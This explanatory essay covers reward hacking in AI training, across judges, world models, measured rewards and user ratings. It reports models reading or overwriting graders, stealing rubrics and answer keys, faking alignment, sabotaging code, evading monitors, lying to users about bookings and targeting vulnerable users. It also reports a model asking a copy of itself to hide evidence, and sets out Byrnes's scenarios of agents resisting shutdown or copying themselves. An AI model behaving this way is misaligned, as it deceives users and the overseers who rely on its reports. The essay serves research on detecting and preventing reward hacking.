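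More data delays the peak, but with quickly diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the measurement with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The highest gold score grew in line with the square root of log M, where M is the number of labelled comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root by only 40%. In several settings log M fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. Their theory also implies that the policy should move only about log M in KL divergence from its starting point, because the comparisons can't support gains from going further. They tested this with best-of-n sampling and by reweighting existing answers, without training a policy.

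Language-model judges show the same pattern. As described earlier, one policy's medical score rose and then fell when the policy trained with a weak judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), policies trained against frozen judges that had no reference answers did not improve in true performance. Policy size had a mixed effect on how readily policies got wrong answers accepted. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports similar failures from production systems that automatically rewrote a model's instructions to raise a judge's score. Some rewrites imitated the judge's phrasing, and some exploited answer labels that had leaked from the environment.

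A similar thing can happen to a robot without any training. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a model predicted the reward of several candidate actions, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring one. With a perfect predictor, considering more candidates raised safe completion from 43.8% to 49.8% across 60 cases. With one particular error in the predictor, going from 30 candidates to 75 reduced safe completion from 82% to 70% on a group of human-safety tasks and raised violations from 10% to 18%. The researchers selected that group because the effect was strong there. In a frying-pan task with a different predictor error, the predicted reward of the chosen actions rose from 0.119 to 0.196 while their true reward fell from 0.0036 to −0.0014. The robot almost never completed that task, so the result doesn't show a loss of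 skill.

A second judge can reveal over-optimisation. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) graded the policy every 20 steps with the training judge and with a stronger judge from another model family. If the training judge scored every answer too high by the same amount, the two judges' score curves would run parallel. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the policy is changing to suit the training judge.

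A second judge can only detect errors it doesn't share. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* cites an experiment in which policies trained against judges that reason at length did well with a gold judge partly by producing adversarial outputs, which exploit a judge's weaknesses. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also concludes that better reasoning doesn't necessarily make an evaluator harder to exploit. When two judges might make the same mistake, only people or real outcomes can show whether their verdicts are right.

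### Shortcuts in what the judge learned

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as a sum of three parts:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer, B is the effect of the judge's biases, and ε is random noise. Typical biases favour answers that are long, flatter the user, or claim to be correct. Training uses only J, so it can raise B while $r_{\text{true}}$ stays the same or falls, which is called reward hacking.

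The judge that Li and colleagues trained picked up a bias from its training data, which consisted of long correct solutions and short incorrect ones. In that data, length and style predicted the right verdict as well as correctness did and were much easier to detect. Li and colleagues argue that a model first learns whichever pattern gives the strongest signal per example, intended or not. They base this on case studies and known tendencies of neural networks rather than a proof, but it explains why the judge never needed to check the mathematics.

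The shortcut showed up only on a test that balanced the sources. The judge's written reasoning did not reveal it, and a test set drawn from the same sources would not have either, because long answers were correct there too. Li and colleagues also noticed that output length on the validation set had stopped increasing, which they took as a sign that the model was no longer exploring.

Huang and colleagues tested reward models for shortcuts on cases where they knew the right verdict. They played recordings of successful attempts backwards, added "do not" to instructions, and swapped the order of two steps. The reward models still gave high scores. Those scores depended on the words and objects involved, and largely not on what had changed or in what order. An agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine could therefore earn reward just for picking up the tool.

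Policies find some shortcuts that nobody anticipated. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* cites earlier work in which models fooled the judge by writing long evaluations of their own answers. Correcting for a known shortcut may not stop the drift. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on length, but correcting for length did not remove over-optimisation and may have made it worse. The formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, so a policy can drift even when no separate model gives the verdicts.

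Training can drift even when the judge applies its criteria correctly, because the criteria themselves can be flawed. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites evidence that policies learn to meet a rubric's literal criteria while their answers get worse overall. For example, a medical answer could mention every side effect on the list and also recommend a dangerous dose that no criterion covers. A stronger judge using the same list would give that answer the same score. To find the fault, someone has to assess the whole answer without the list.

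### A judge that changes with the agent

A frozen judge can't learn about a trick that the agent discovers during training. Updating the judge could fix this if the updates include information about which attempts really succeeded. If the judge learns only from its own verdicts or the agent's output, nothing keeps its verdicts in line with success at the task.

Li and colleagues repeatedly trained a judge on its own earlier verdicts, and it came to reject nearly everything. The judge had no list of criteria, so it had to infer from each conversation what the user wanted and then decide whether the response provided it. Its criticisms looked reasonable in every round, but it accepted fewer responses than in the round before. The responses were the same each time, so the drop must have come from a change in the judge.

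In ordinary training the agent changes along with the judge, which makes the judge's drift harder to see. Suppose an agent stays at 20% true success, and its judge always accepts 90% of successes. If the judge drifts from accepting 10% of failures to accepting 75%, the share of attempts it accepts rises from 26% to 78%. Someone watching this number would think the agent had improved greatly. To tell drift from improvement, a developer can keep a fixed set of old attempts with known outcomes and have every new version of the judge score them. If the scores change, the judge has changed. The test won't show how the judge treats tricks the agent invented later, because no old attempt contains them.

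A judge can also be an earlier version of the model being trained. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which such a judge decides which of two answers is better. The judge is likely to approve mistakes that it makes confidently itself.

Rewards for agreement show this drift most clearly. In the earlier example, a model solved a problem 40% of the time, and rewarding its most common answer could raise that to nearly 100%. Suppose instead that a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 30%. The wrong answer will usually be the most common, so training is likely to reinforce it until the model gives almost no other answer. Agreement rises from 40% to nearly 100% in both cases, but checking a few answers against a key would distinguish them.

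*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, lists such self-confirming loops among the characteristic failures of systems that improve themselves. It ranks sources of feedback from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's assessment of itself at the bottom, and reports that systems have improved most with feedback near the top. This is a pattern across published work, not a controlled comparison, and tasks with proof checkers may be easier to improve on for other reasons, such as having millions of practice problems.

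### Errors in the imagined world

When an agent practises in a world model, it can also exploit the model's errors. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, gave an early and clear example. In their task, from the video game Doom, the agent had to dodge fireballs that monsters threw from across a room. The score was the number of time steps the agent survived, up to 2,100, and 750 counted as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 attempts by an agent that moved at random and trained a world model on them to predict the next moment of the game and whether the agent would die. The agent then practised entirely inside this model.

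In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed. The real game did not work that way. The world model had learned from random play, and the agent had found situations where the model's predictions were wrong. The agent also had access to the model's internal state, which made these errors easier to find.

The researchers could make the imagined world more random by raising a setting called the temperature. They trained an agent at each of several temperatures and tested it 100 times in the real game:

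| Temperature of the imagined world | Average score in the imagined world | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The agent with the highest imagined score did worst in the real game, scoring slightly below the 210 of an agent that moved at random. At the lowest temperature the agent didn't need a trick, because the monsters in the imagined world never fired, whatever it did. As a result, it never learned to dodge.

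The reward in this experiment was a simple, exact count of time steps, so there was no bias toward long answers and no risk of confusing an empty gripper with a full one. A better judge would not have helped, because the error was in the imagined game, not in how it was scored.

Current world models produce much more realistic video, but the problem remains. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a world model predicting a successful grasp while the real robot fails. The paper gives two reasons why errors grow. First, mistakes accumulate because the model builds on its own output, as in HaWMPO. If every eight-frame piece had a 1% chance of introducing a false event, a 128-frame clip would contain one 15% of the time, and a 512-frame clip 47% of the time. Second, as the policy improves, it takes actions unlike those in the world model's training data. Predictions are less reliable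 for those actions, and training then rewards the policy for finding the errors.

Jiang and colleagues' tests in LIBERO, the set of simulated manipulation tasks, suggest that the problem is worse on longer tasks. They tested WMPO, an earlier method that also trains policies inside a video model, starting from a policy that had seen one demonstration of each task. Success rose from 36.4% to 65.4% on one group of tasks but stayed at 13.8% on the group with the longest tasks. They attribute the lack of improvement to an unreliable world model, although long tasks are also harder to learn for other reasons.

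A judge that watches only generated video cannot detect the most harmful of these errors. It can reject a clip in which a cup passes through a shelf, because the fault is visible. But a clip may show a firm grasp when the same movements would drop the cup in a real kitchen. If its frames look exactly like those of a real success, any judge, however capable, must give both clips the same verdict. Filtering out the visible errors also leaves the policy free to exploit the ones that look real. In the HaWMPO experiments, a standard measure of image quality did worse than chance at identifying clips that showed something false.

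Inside the training loop, imagined success rises and the videos look convincing. To find the error, someone has to carry out the same actions in the real environment and compare the results with the world model's predictions. Ha and Schmidhuber did this for a whole policy by testing it in the real game. Comparing individual clips with real footage also shows which movements the model gets wrong, but only for movements that have already been recorded.

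## Do rewards taken from real consequences avoid these failures?

Rewards from real outcomes avoid some of the failures of model judges. A world model can wrongly show a grasp holding, but in a real kitchen the cup would fall, and a long explanation doesn't change the reading on a scale under the shelf. A measured signal is still only a proxy for what people want, though, and training favours whatever raises it most easily. AI developers have seen this with coding agents that tampered with their own tests and a chatbot that flattered its users.

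### Steps, sleep and heart rate

The signals that Silver and Sutton propose for a health assistant, such as resting heart rate, sleep and steps, tend to improve as a person gets healthier, but they can also improve for other reasons. Beta blockers, a common heart medicine, lower resting heart rate without making people fitter. Sedatives can lengthen sleep without making it restful. Walking 10,000 steps raises the step count but may further damage an injured knee. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) describes an agent attaching the tracker to a paint shaker, which raises the step count without any walking.

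The formula that splits a judge's score into true quality, bias and noise also applies to these readings. A step counter's bias includes counts caused by anything other than walking that shakes the device. Flattery doesn't affect the counter, but a policy can still learn to increase this bias without improving the user's health.

Combining signals helps only if the weights are right. Suppose the reward is one point for every 1,000 daily steps, plus one for every hour of sleep, minus half a point for each beat per minute of heart rate. A beta blocker that lowers the heart rate by ten beats per minute adds five points, as much as 5,000 extra steps. Even if the drug tires the user, who then walks 2,000 fewer steps a day, the agent still gains three points by recommending it. A smaller weight on heart rate would weaken this incentive, but it would also reduce the reward for real fitness.

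An agent can learn from a signal only if its actions affect the signal, so no designer can fully isolate the health data from the agent. Sutton and Barto's rule that the agent must not be able to change its reward at will is easy to follow in Go, where no move changes how the game is scored. In a real home, the agent acts in an environment that includes the tracker, the user's body, and possibly the software that calculates the score.

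### Coding agents and their tests

The clearest evidence comes from software, where a program runs the agent's code and measures the result. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, describes how OpenAI's o3 model got impossibly high scores on some of METR's tasks. One task was to write a fast program for a graphics processor. o3's program searched the running scoring software for the correct answer, which the software had already worked out, and returned it. The program also disabled a step needed to measure its running time, so it seemed almost infinitely fast. In another case, o3 redefined "equal" so that any comparison of its answer with the correct one would succeed.

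How often o3 did this depended on the task. METR found such hacks in 0.7% of o3's attempts at HCAST, a set of software tasks. They were more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, or 30% or more of attempts. On one of those tasks, o3 eventually hacked in every attempt. METR suggests this is because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though those tasks were also harder and used different supporting software. If that explanation is right, a developer can make a measured reward much safer by keeping the agent away from the code that computes it.

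Misunderstanding the task does not explain the behaviour. After o3 produced its plan for the graphics task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On another task, METR told o3 either to solve the problem in the intended way or not to cheat, and o3 still planned to hack in most of the 20 runs with each instruction. METR paid people for high scores on its tasks but knew of only one who had cheated in this way. However, people also had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

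The models received no reward for their scores in METR's tests. METR infers that they learned to cheat in training, where similar tests did determine the reward, so the results are indirect evidence about training.

Later measurements vary widely. *EvilGenie* (2025) gave three commercial coding agents 145 programming problems with clear instructions. The agents wrote the expected test results into their code on at most 2.1% of the problems, and one agent deleted the test file on 3.4%. On nine problems with ambiguous instructions, one agent wrote in the expected results on two, another on three and the third on four. Across a larger group of models, hacking showed no significant trend over time. Models that solved more problems generally hacked less, but the hacking may have moved to tasks harder than those in the benchmark.

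Recent models have often hacked on harder tasks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) cites a METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of tasks, often by trying to steal the grading rubric. Anthropic found that the same model sometimes worked out which public benchmark it was taking and looked for the answer key online. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failures.

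In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The answer depended on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of attempts that cheated | Estimated time horizon |
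|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. A developer who read only the test results would have estimated the model's ability at more than twenty times the figure from METR's standard method. The tests ran real code and recorded real results, but the error had the same effect as a lenient judge's false positives.

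### What cheating can teach a model

A model that learns to cheat on tests may also learn to misbehave in other ways. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, told a pretrained model about ways to cheat and then trained it on coding tasks from the company's real training programme. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to fake agreement with its developers' aims, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage code, although nobody had trained it to do so. Standard safety training on chat-style prompts corrected its behaviour in chats but not in longer tasks where it acted by itself. When the researchers presented cheating as acceptable during training, the model still cheated, but the other misbehaviour did not develop.

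The researchers supplied the tricks, so the experiment shows what can happen after a model learns to cheat, not how often models learn to cheat in ordinary training. It still makes badly protected tests a more serious concern, because an agent that exploits one might become less trustworthy elsewhere as well as waste its training on a useless skill.

One remedy is to have a second model watch for cheating and lower the reward when it finds some. METR warns that this also rewards cheating that the monitor misses, and it cites experiments in which models under strong training pressure learned to evade a monitor. METR prefers to use the monitor to find weaknesses in the scoring code and then repair the code. This is harder, since each repair covers only the tricks that someone has found, but it doesn't reward the agent for hiding its cheating.

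### Is a thumbs-up a consequence?

People can also supply rewards by reacting to what an agent does for them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and it does not isolate the effect of the ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

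Before release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded well. In this case, the opinions of a few experts were a better guide than measurements of real users' reactions.

Silver and Sutton's distinction between tasting a cake and rating its recipe helps explain why. A user gives a thumbs-up after reading the answer, so it measures one real consequence, the user's reaction. But if the user asked whether to stop taking a medicine, the answer's value depends on what happens over the following months. The user is prejudging that outcome, and may know less than an expert rater.

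In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A rating given a month later would reflect more of the answer's consequences, but fewer users would give one, and many would have forgotten the answer.

### Training a model to please its users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when such ratings become the main reward. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter language model that had already received safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users and was trained on their positive or negative feedback. Another language model played the users, because experimenting on real people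 would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

In one setting, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the user from travelling at all. In another, users said they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence and rewarded the model for supporting them, so it learned to encourage them. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, and similar ones appeared in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

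A false claim that a flight is booked earns a good rating only because the user rates it before finding out. If the user rated the model at the airport, the lie would earn nothing. Waiting would not fix every case, however. In a third setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, then tried it and reported a pleasant experience. They gave their ratings after acting, as with the cake, but long before any illness. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic, since they assumed that the harmful choice always felt good.

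They then made only 2% of the users in the drugs-and-theft setting easy to manipulate. The model learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and encouraged only them, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. If vulnerable users reward only encouragement and all others reward only good advice, a model that always gives good advice earns 0.98 on average, and one that singles out the vulnerable users earns 1.00. The developer would see satisfaction rise from 98% to 100%, but the figure would not show that the gain came from encouraging vulnerable users.

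Standard tests didn't reveal the harm either. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original on benchmarks for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training data, even when they made up three-quarters of it, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better. In the booking task, though, the model trained this way discouraged users from travelling instead of lying about whether the booking had succeeded. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather.

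The main weakness of these experiments is that the users are simulated, so their reactions are another model's guesses about people. Williams and colleagues reply that the result needs only a small minority of real users to react this way. They also point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will score its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. However, it often knows a good deal about its user. A frozen judge has the same advantage as an anonymous rater, since its blind spots are the same in every conversation and a developer can look for them.

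### The cost of waiting for real outcomes

Learning from real consequences also takes many trials when successes are rare, and a long time when outcomes are slow to arrive. Suppose an agent proposes drugs, and one proposal in 1,000 works. GRPO with groups of eight attempts, as in the earlier examples, would find a success in fewer than 1% of its groups. It learns from differences in reward within a group, so it would need about 125 groups on average, or 1,000 trials, before it had anything to learn from. A real trial of a drug can take years.

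When an outcome does arrive, the agent must work out which of its actions caused it. Silver and Sutton's language tutor might teach 180 lessons before an exam. Yang, Jiang and colleagues report that nearly all methods for training language models credit actions with the full result at the end of the attempt, without using learned estimates along the way. With such a method, a good exam result would encourage the tutor's bad lessons along with its good ones. Suppose one way of teaching a lesson raises a student's exam result by half a point, while luck and other differences between students spread the results by about ten points. An experiment would need more than 6,000 students in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

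Silver and Sutton want to revive *value functions*, which are learned estimates of the total reward still to come. The tutor could estimate the exam result after every lesson and learn from each change in the estimate, without waiting for the exam. But until the exam, the tutor is training on a prediction. The real result eventually corrects that prediction, but by then a student may have spent months on poor lessons.

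An agent that learns from real consequences will also cause some bad ones. Silver and Sutton suggest that an assistant could improve the medicines it recommends by asking users about their headaches. If a drug seriously harms one user in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that none of the first 1,000 users will be harmed. The agent would keep recommending the drug because the reports were good, and could learn about the harm only after someone had suffered it. If it scores the drug 1 for each relieved headache and −1 for the serious harm, even an accurate average score will barely reflect the harm. A model judge trained on medical literature, or a doctor, could reject the drug before anyone takes it.

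### A reward function that the user corrects

Silver and Sutton's answer to the faults of single measurements is a neural network that learns from each user's feedback how to combine the signals. They describe this as optimisation at two levels. In symbols, let φ be the settings of the reward network, $r_\phi(x_t)$ the reward it calculates from the signals $x_t$ at step t, and F the user's satisfaction with a policy:

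$$\max_{\phi}\; F(\pi_\phi)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \pi_\phi=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_\phi(x_t)\Big]$$

At the lower level, the agent looks for the policy that earns the most reward under the current settings. At the upper level, the system changes the settings so that the resulting policy satisfies the user. For example, if the beta blocker leaves the user tired and they complain, the system would reduce the weight on resting heart rate. The tracker might record thousands of readings between complaints, so a few human judgements could guide a lot of learning.

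This should work best for faults that the user notices early. It would probably stop the health assistant from recommending a drug that causes immediate fatigue, but it would not reveal slow damage to a knee or a failed booking that the user thinks went through. A footnote in the essay can also be read to mean that the user's feedback is the agent's single overall reward and the measured signals are a means of earning it. On that reading, the system has the same weakness as a thumbs-up, although the agent has better information to work with.

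The reward network also resembles a judge that changes with the agent. Unlike the judge trained on its own verdicts, it gets outside information from the user's complaints. But if the agent can influence what the user says, part of that information comes from the agent itself.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", but argue that developers can often correct a bad reward function step by step. Their example is a standard thought experiment, an agent that maximises paperclip production. Its reward could change in response to signs of human concern, before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They compare this with the way people set goals for one another and revise them when someone games the system.

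### Would the agent want what its user wants?

Byrnes agrees that agents of this kind could become extremely capable. But he argues that nobody knows how to write a reward function that would make such an agent care about its users, and that choosing among flawed reward functions doesn't help. He imagines a system that can set the weights on a hundred real-world measurements. If every combination of weights would lead a sufficiently capable agent to do something dangerous, no method of choosing the weights would make that agent safe.

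His examples use the essay's own goals. An agent rewarded for fitness readings could earn more by forcing the user to exercise and preventing anyone from switching it off. An agent rewarded for Spanish results over five years could bribe or threaten the examiner. Adding the user's feedback to the reward would give the agent a reason to force the user to give good feedback, and adding signs of distress would give it a reason to alter the people who show them.

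These examples assume an agent far more capable than today's fitness apps. Byrnes accepts that developers can correct weaker agents by training them, seeing what they do, changing the reward and trying again. He argues that this stops working once an agent can predict the correction and plan around it, perhaps by behaving well until it has copied itself somewhere else. Value functions make this worse because an agent uses its learned estimates to judge a new plan before the real reward has rated any plan like it. The reward can correct a wrong estimate afterwards, but that is too late if the agent has already rewritten the reward function.

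He also rejects the comparison with people who set goals for one another. He estimates that more than 95% of people have innate social drives that make them care about others and want to follow norms. Current language models pick up much of their decent behaviour by imitating human text. An agent that learned almost entirely from rewards would have neither source of decency unless somebody built one in. It could understand its user's feelings well and use that knowledge only to get more reward.

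In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver had already discussed the paperclip case. He said that a system whose overall goal is to support human well-being would notice distress and change the combination of signals, though he didn't claim to have the answers. This assumes that "support human well-being" can be written as a reward function, and Byrnes's complaint is that nobody can do that. Sutton has asked in a talk whether people who fear AIs that don't yet exist are projecting their fear onto something unfamiliar. Byrnes replies that Sutton already predicts future agents' abilities from their algorithms, and that their motives can be predicted the same way.

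A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking before they can build extremely capable agents, in which case they would have a solution by the time such agents became dangerous. Byrnes expected ordinary correction to keep working for a while, and thought o3's dishonesty was a minor training problem that companies would fix very soon without new ideas. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, more than a year later, count against both expectations, because the model was more capable and METR caught it cheating more often. If developers can't easily remove cheating that they can see, users are unlikely to correct subtler faults through occasional ratings.

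METR also mentions incidents, reported by OpenAI, in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. This is a small-scale version of the interference that Byrnes fears. METR is somewhat reassured that OpenAI caught and reported such incidents, and it does not think the model could fully automate AI research. It would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

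To support his general claim, Byrnes says he will find a way to game any reward function that someone writes down. This is persuasive evidence that such flaws are easy to find, but it doesn't prove that every possible reward function has a catastrophic one, and Byrnes himself thinks a solution probably exists. Another commenter pointed out that a mathematician would probably refuse a drug that only gave her the feeling of having proved the Riemann hypothesis, so some kinds of learning do produce minds that don't simply chase the reward signal. Byrnes is researching where such motives come from in the human brain, and he says nobody yet understands that part of the brain.

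### Which failures of judges remain?

| Failure with a judge | With a measured real outcome |
|---|---|
| The agent exploits errors in a generated world | Gone, because the real world produces the consequences |
| The judge misreads what happened, such as an empty gripper | Gone if an instrument registers the fact itself, but the instrument may accept something else, such as a stone on the scale |
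| The judge prefers long, confident or flattering answers | Gone for physical and programmed measurements, but present in users' ratings |
| The judge's standard drifts as it trains | Gone for a fixed instrument, but possible when the user's feedback adjusts the reward |
| More training raises the reward and lowers true performance | Remains wherever the measurement and the goal differ |
| Every attempt gets the same score | Often worse, because real successes can be rare and slow |

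Judges undervalue plans that use strategies they don't recognise, and rewarding measured outcomes avoids this, as Silver and Sutton claim. But rewarding any method that raises a measurement also rewards cheats that nobody foresaw. A program that replaces the scorer can get the same test score as a brilliant one, though someone who reads the programs can often tell which is which.

METR used both kinds of evidence in its own search for cheating. On RE-Bench, it inspected runs with suspiciously high scores. On HCAST, where scores had a fixed maximum, it asked a language model to read the agent's work and flag possible cheating. It then compared the methods on one set of runs by an earlier Claude model. Both methods found the same two cases of cheating, the language model alone found two more, and the scores alone revealed one more.

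## How much contact with the real world does a judged agent need?

METR combined measured outcomes with a judge's verdicts in its search for cheating, and developers can do the same during training. Verdicts take little time or labor, but a real attempt takes up a robot's time, and a person has to put the objects back and check the result. Developers therefore want to know how few real outcomes an agent can learn from, and when in training it needs them.

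### Practising in imagination, checking on a robot

In *VLAW*, a robot arm practised five kinds of task that are hard to simulate: stacking blocks, opening a book, wiping marks off a whiteboard, scooping snacks into a bowl and drawing a circle. The policy first learned from 25 expert demonstrations of each. In each of two training rounds that followed, the robot made 50 real attempts per task, and the researchers recorded which ones succeeded. They trained a video world model on all the attempts, including the failures. The policy then made 500 imagined attempts per task inside the updated world model, and a judge picked out the apparent successes. The policy then trained to imitate those imagined successes and its own real ones.

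The failures mattered because a world model that has seen mostly expert demonstrations tends to show attempts succeeding. To measure this, the researchers replayed 50 recorded sequences of movements inside the world model, 30 of which had succeeded in reality and 20 of which had failed. A world model fine-tuned only on expert demonstrations showed 11 of the 20 failures as successes. After further training on the robot's own attempts, it showed only one failure as a success, but it got four of the 30 successes wrong, up from two.

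The judge needed real outcomes too. It was a small vision-language model that assessed each attempt from 16 frames, and the researchers found it too inaccurate until they trained it on success labels from the first round. Even then, its yes-or-no answers accepted 8 of the 18 failures in the hand-labelled sample. If the judge had made errors at the same rate on imagined attempts by the starting policy, which succeeded 46% of the time, about 43% of the attempts it accepted would have been failures, and the policy would have learned to imitate them. The researchers therefore accepted an attempt only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 80%, and they report that this greatly reduced false positives.

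After two rounds, the robot succeeded in 86.8% of attempts, up from 46.0%. (The paper's abstract gives the gain as 39.2 points, but its detailed results give 40.8.) Another policy, which had the same number of real attempts but trained only on its real successes, reached 75.2%. Real attempts therefore account for about 29 of the 41 points, and imagined practice added about 12. Each policy had 250 test trials, so chance would produce a 12-point gap about once in a thousand times.

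In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) focused on near misses, such as a gripper that closes just beside a cup. Their world model predicts the reward along with the video, so it doesn't need a separate judge. They trained it on 80 to 100 real recordings of each task, including both successes and near misses. When they left out the near misses, the share of generated clips that showed the right outcome fell from 90% to 54%.

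The policy practised in this world model and then tried the tasks on the real robot. Liu and colleagues added the new recordings to the world model's training data and trained the policy again from its starting point. Success at putting a cup on a plate rose from 13.3% to 36.7% after the first round and 50.0% after the second. Success at pushing a cube into a dustpan rose from 26.7% to 40.0% and then 53.3%. The paper reports overall gains of 36.7% and 26.6%, but these are percentage points, and success nearly quadrupled on the cup task and doubled on the cube task. Each figure comes from only 30 trials, and chance would produce a second-round gain this large about one time in seven.

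The robot's behaviour is better evidence that the second round helped. In the first round, the cube-pushing policy learned to move in front of the cube because the world model was inaccurate about what happened there. The real attempts exposed this error, and after the world model trained on them, the next policy moved more precisely.

Liu and colleagues also tried a general-purpose judge on their generated clips. On one simulated task, its verdicts matched the true outcome 58% of the time, compared with 90% for the world model's own reward. Yet a policy trained with a similar judge on that task reached 88.0% success, compared with 91.9% with the built-in reward and 73.9% before training. Here too, a judge's accuracy was a poor guide to how well a policy would learn from it.

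### Fresh attempts are worth more than extra ones

The WoVR experiments separate the number of real attempts from their timing, with the LIBERO simulator standing in for the real world. For each group of ten tasks, Jiang and colleagues collected 1,500 attempts by the starting policy and trained a world model on them. The policy practised in that world model, made another 1,000 attempts in LIBERO, and resumed practising after the researchers updated the world model with the new recordings. Average success across four groups of tasks rose from 40.5% to 69.5%. Training directly on the rewards from 2,500 attempts, without a world model, reached 44.6%.

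They then varied the source of the extra 1,000 attempts on two of the groups. The policy reached 75.8% with only the first 1,500 attempts, 77.5% with another 1,000 from the starting policy, and 82.5% when those 1,000 came from the improved policy instead. The gain was about four times as large with the improved policy's data. The training curves suggest this is because success in the imagined world could keep rising before the update while success in LIBERO lagged behind, whereas the two were closer together afterwards.

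On physical robots, Jiang and colleagues skipped the update to save effort. They collected one batch of real attempts from versions of the policy saved at several points in its early training, so that the world model's data would include a variety of mistakes. With this one batch, success across three tasks rose from 51.1% to 80.0% on a precise arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on a less precise one. The results don't show how long a policy could keep improving without another batch.

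| System | Real recordings per task | Real success before | Real success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VLAW* | 25 demonstrations and 100 attempts | 46.0% | 86.8% |
| Liu and colleagues, cup | 80–100, plus an unstated number in round two | 13.3% | 50.0% |
| Liu and colleagues, cube | 80–100, plus an unstated number in round two | 26.7% | 53.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues, precise arm | 25 demonstrations and 120 attempts | 51.1% | 80.0% |
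| Jiang and colleagues, less precise arm | 50–75 demonstrations and 180–210 attempts | 15.5% | 28.9% |

These systems used roughly 100 to 260 real recordings for each short task. They needed more experience than that, because each world model had already learned from a much larger collection of video. Liu and colleagues' model, for example, had trained on 35,000 simulator recordings. In all three projects, the reward model had also learned from labelled outcomes, whereas the Gemini model that judged SIMA 2's play had only a prompt tuned on a few videos.

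### Rewards for predicting what happens next

A robot's attempt at a task produces an observation after every action as well as a verdict at the end. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes a way to learn from those observations without judging whether the attempt succeeded. A language model first acts in an environment and records what happens. It is then trained to predict the next observation from the history and its latest action. A separate program converts the prediction and the real observation into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the model's reward is 1 if the two lists are close enough and 0 otherwise.

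The researchers tested this in ALFWorld, a text-based household where an agent finds and moves objects. If the agent goes to a side table, for example, the environment lists the things on it. They also used τ²-Bench, where the agent handles customer service requests with software tools and another language model plays the customer. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. The ALFWorld model had seven billion parameters, and the τ²-Bench model had eight billion.

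| Reward during training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Correct output format only | 15.1 | 32.2 |
| Prediction close to the real observation | 32.6 | 38.8 |
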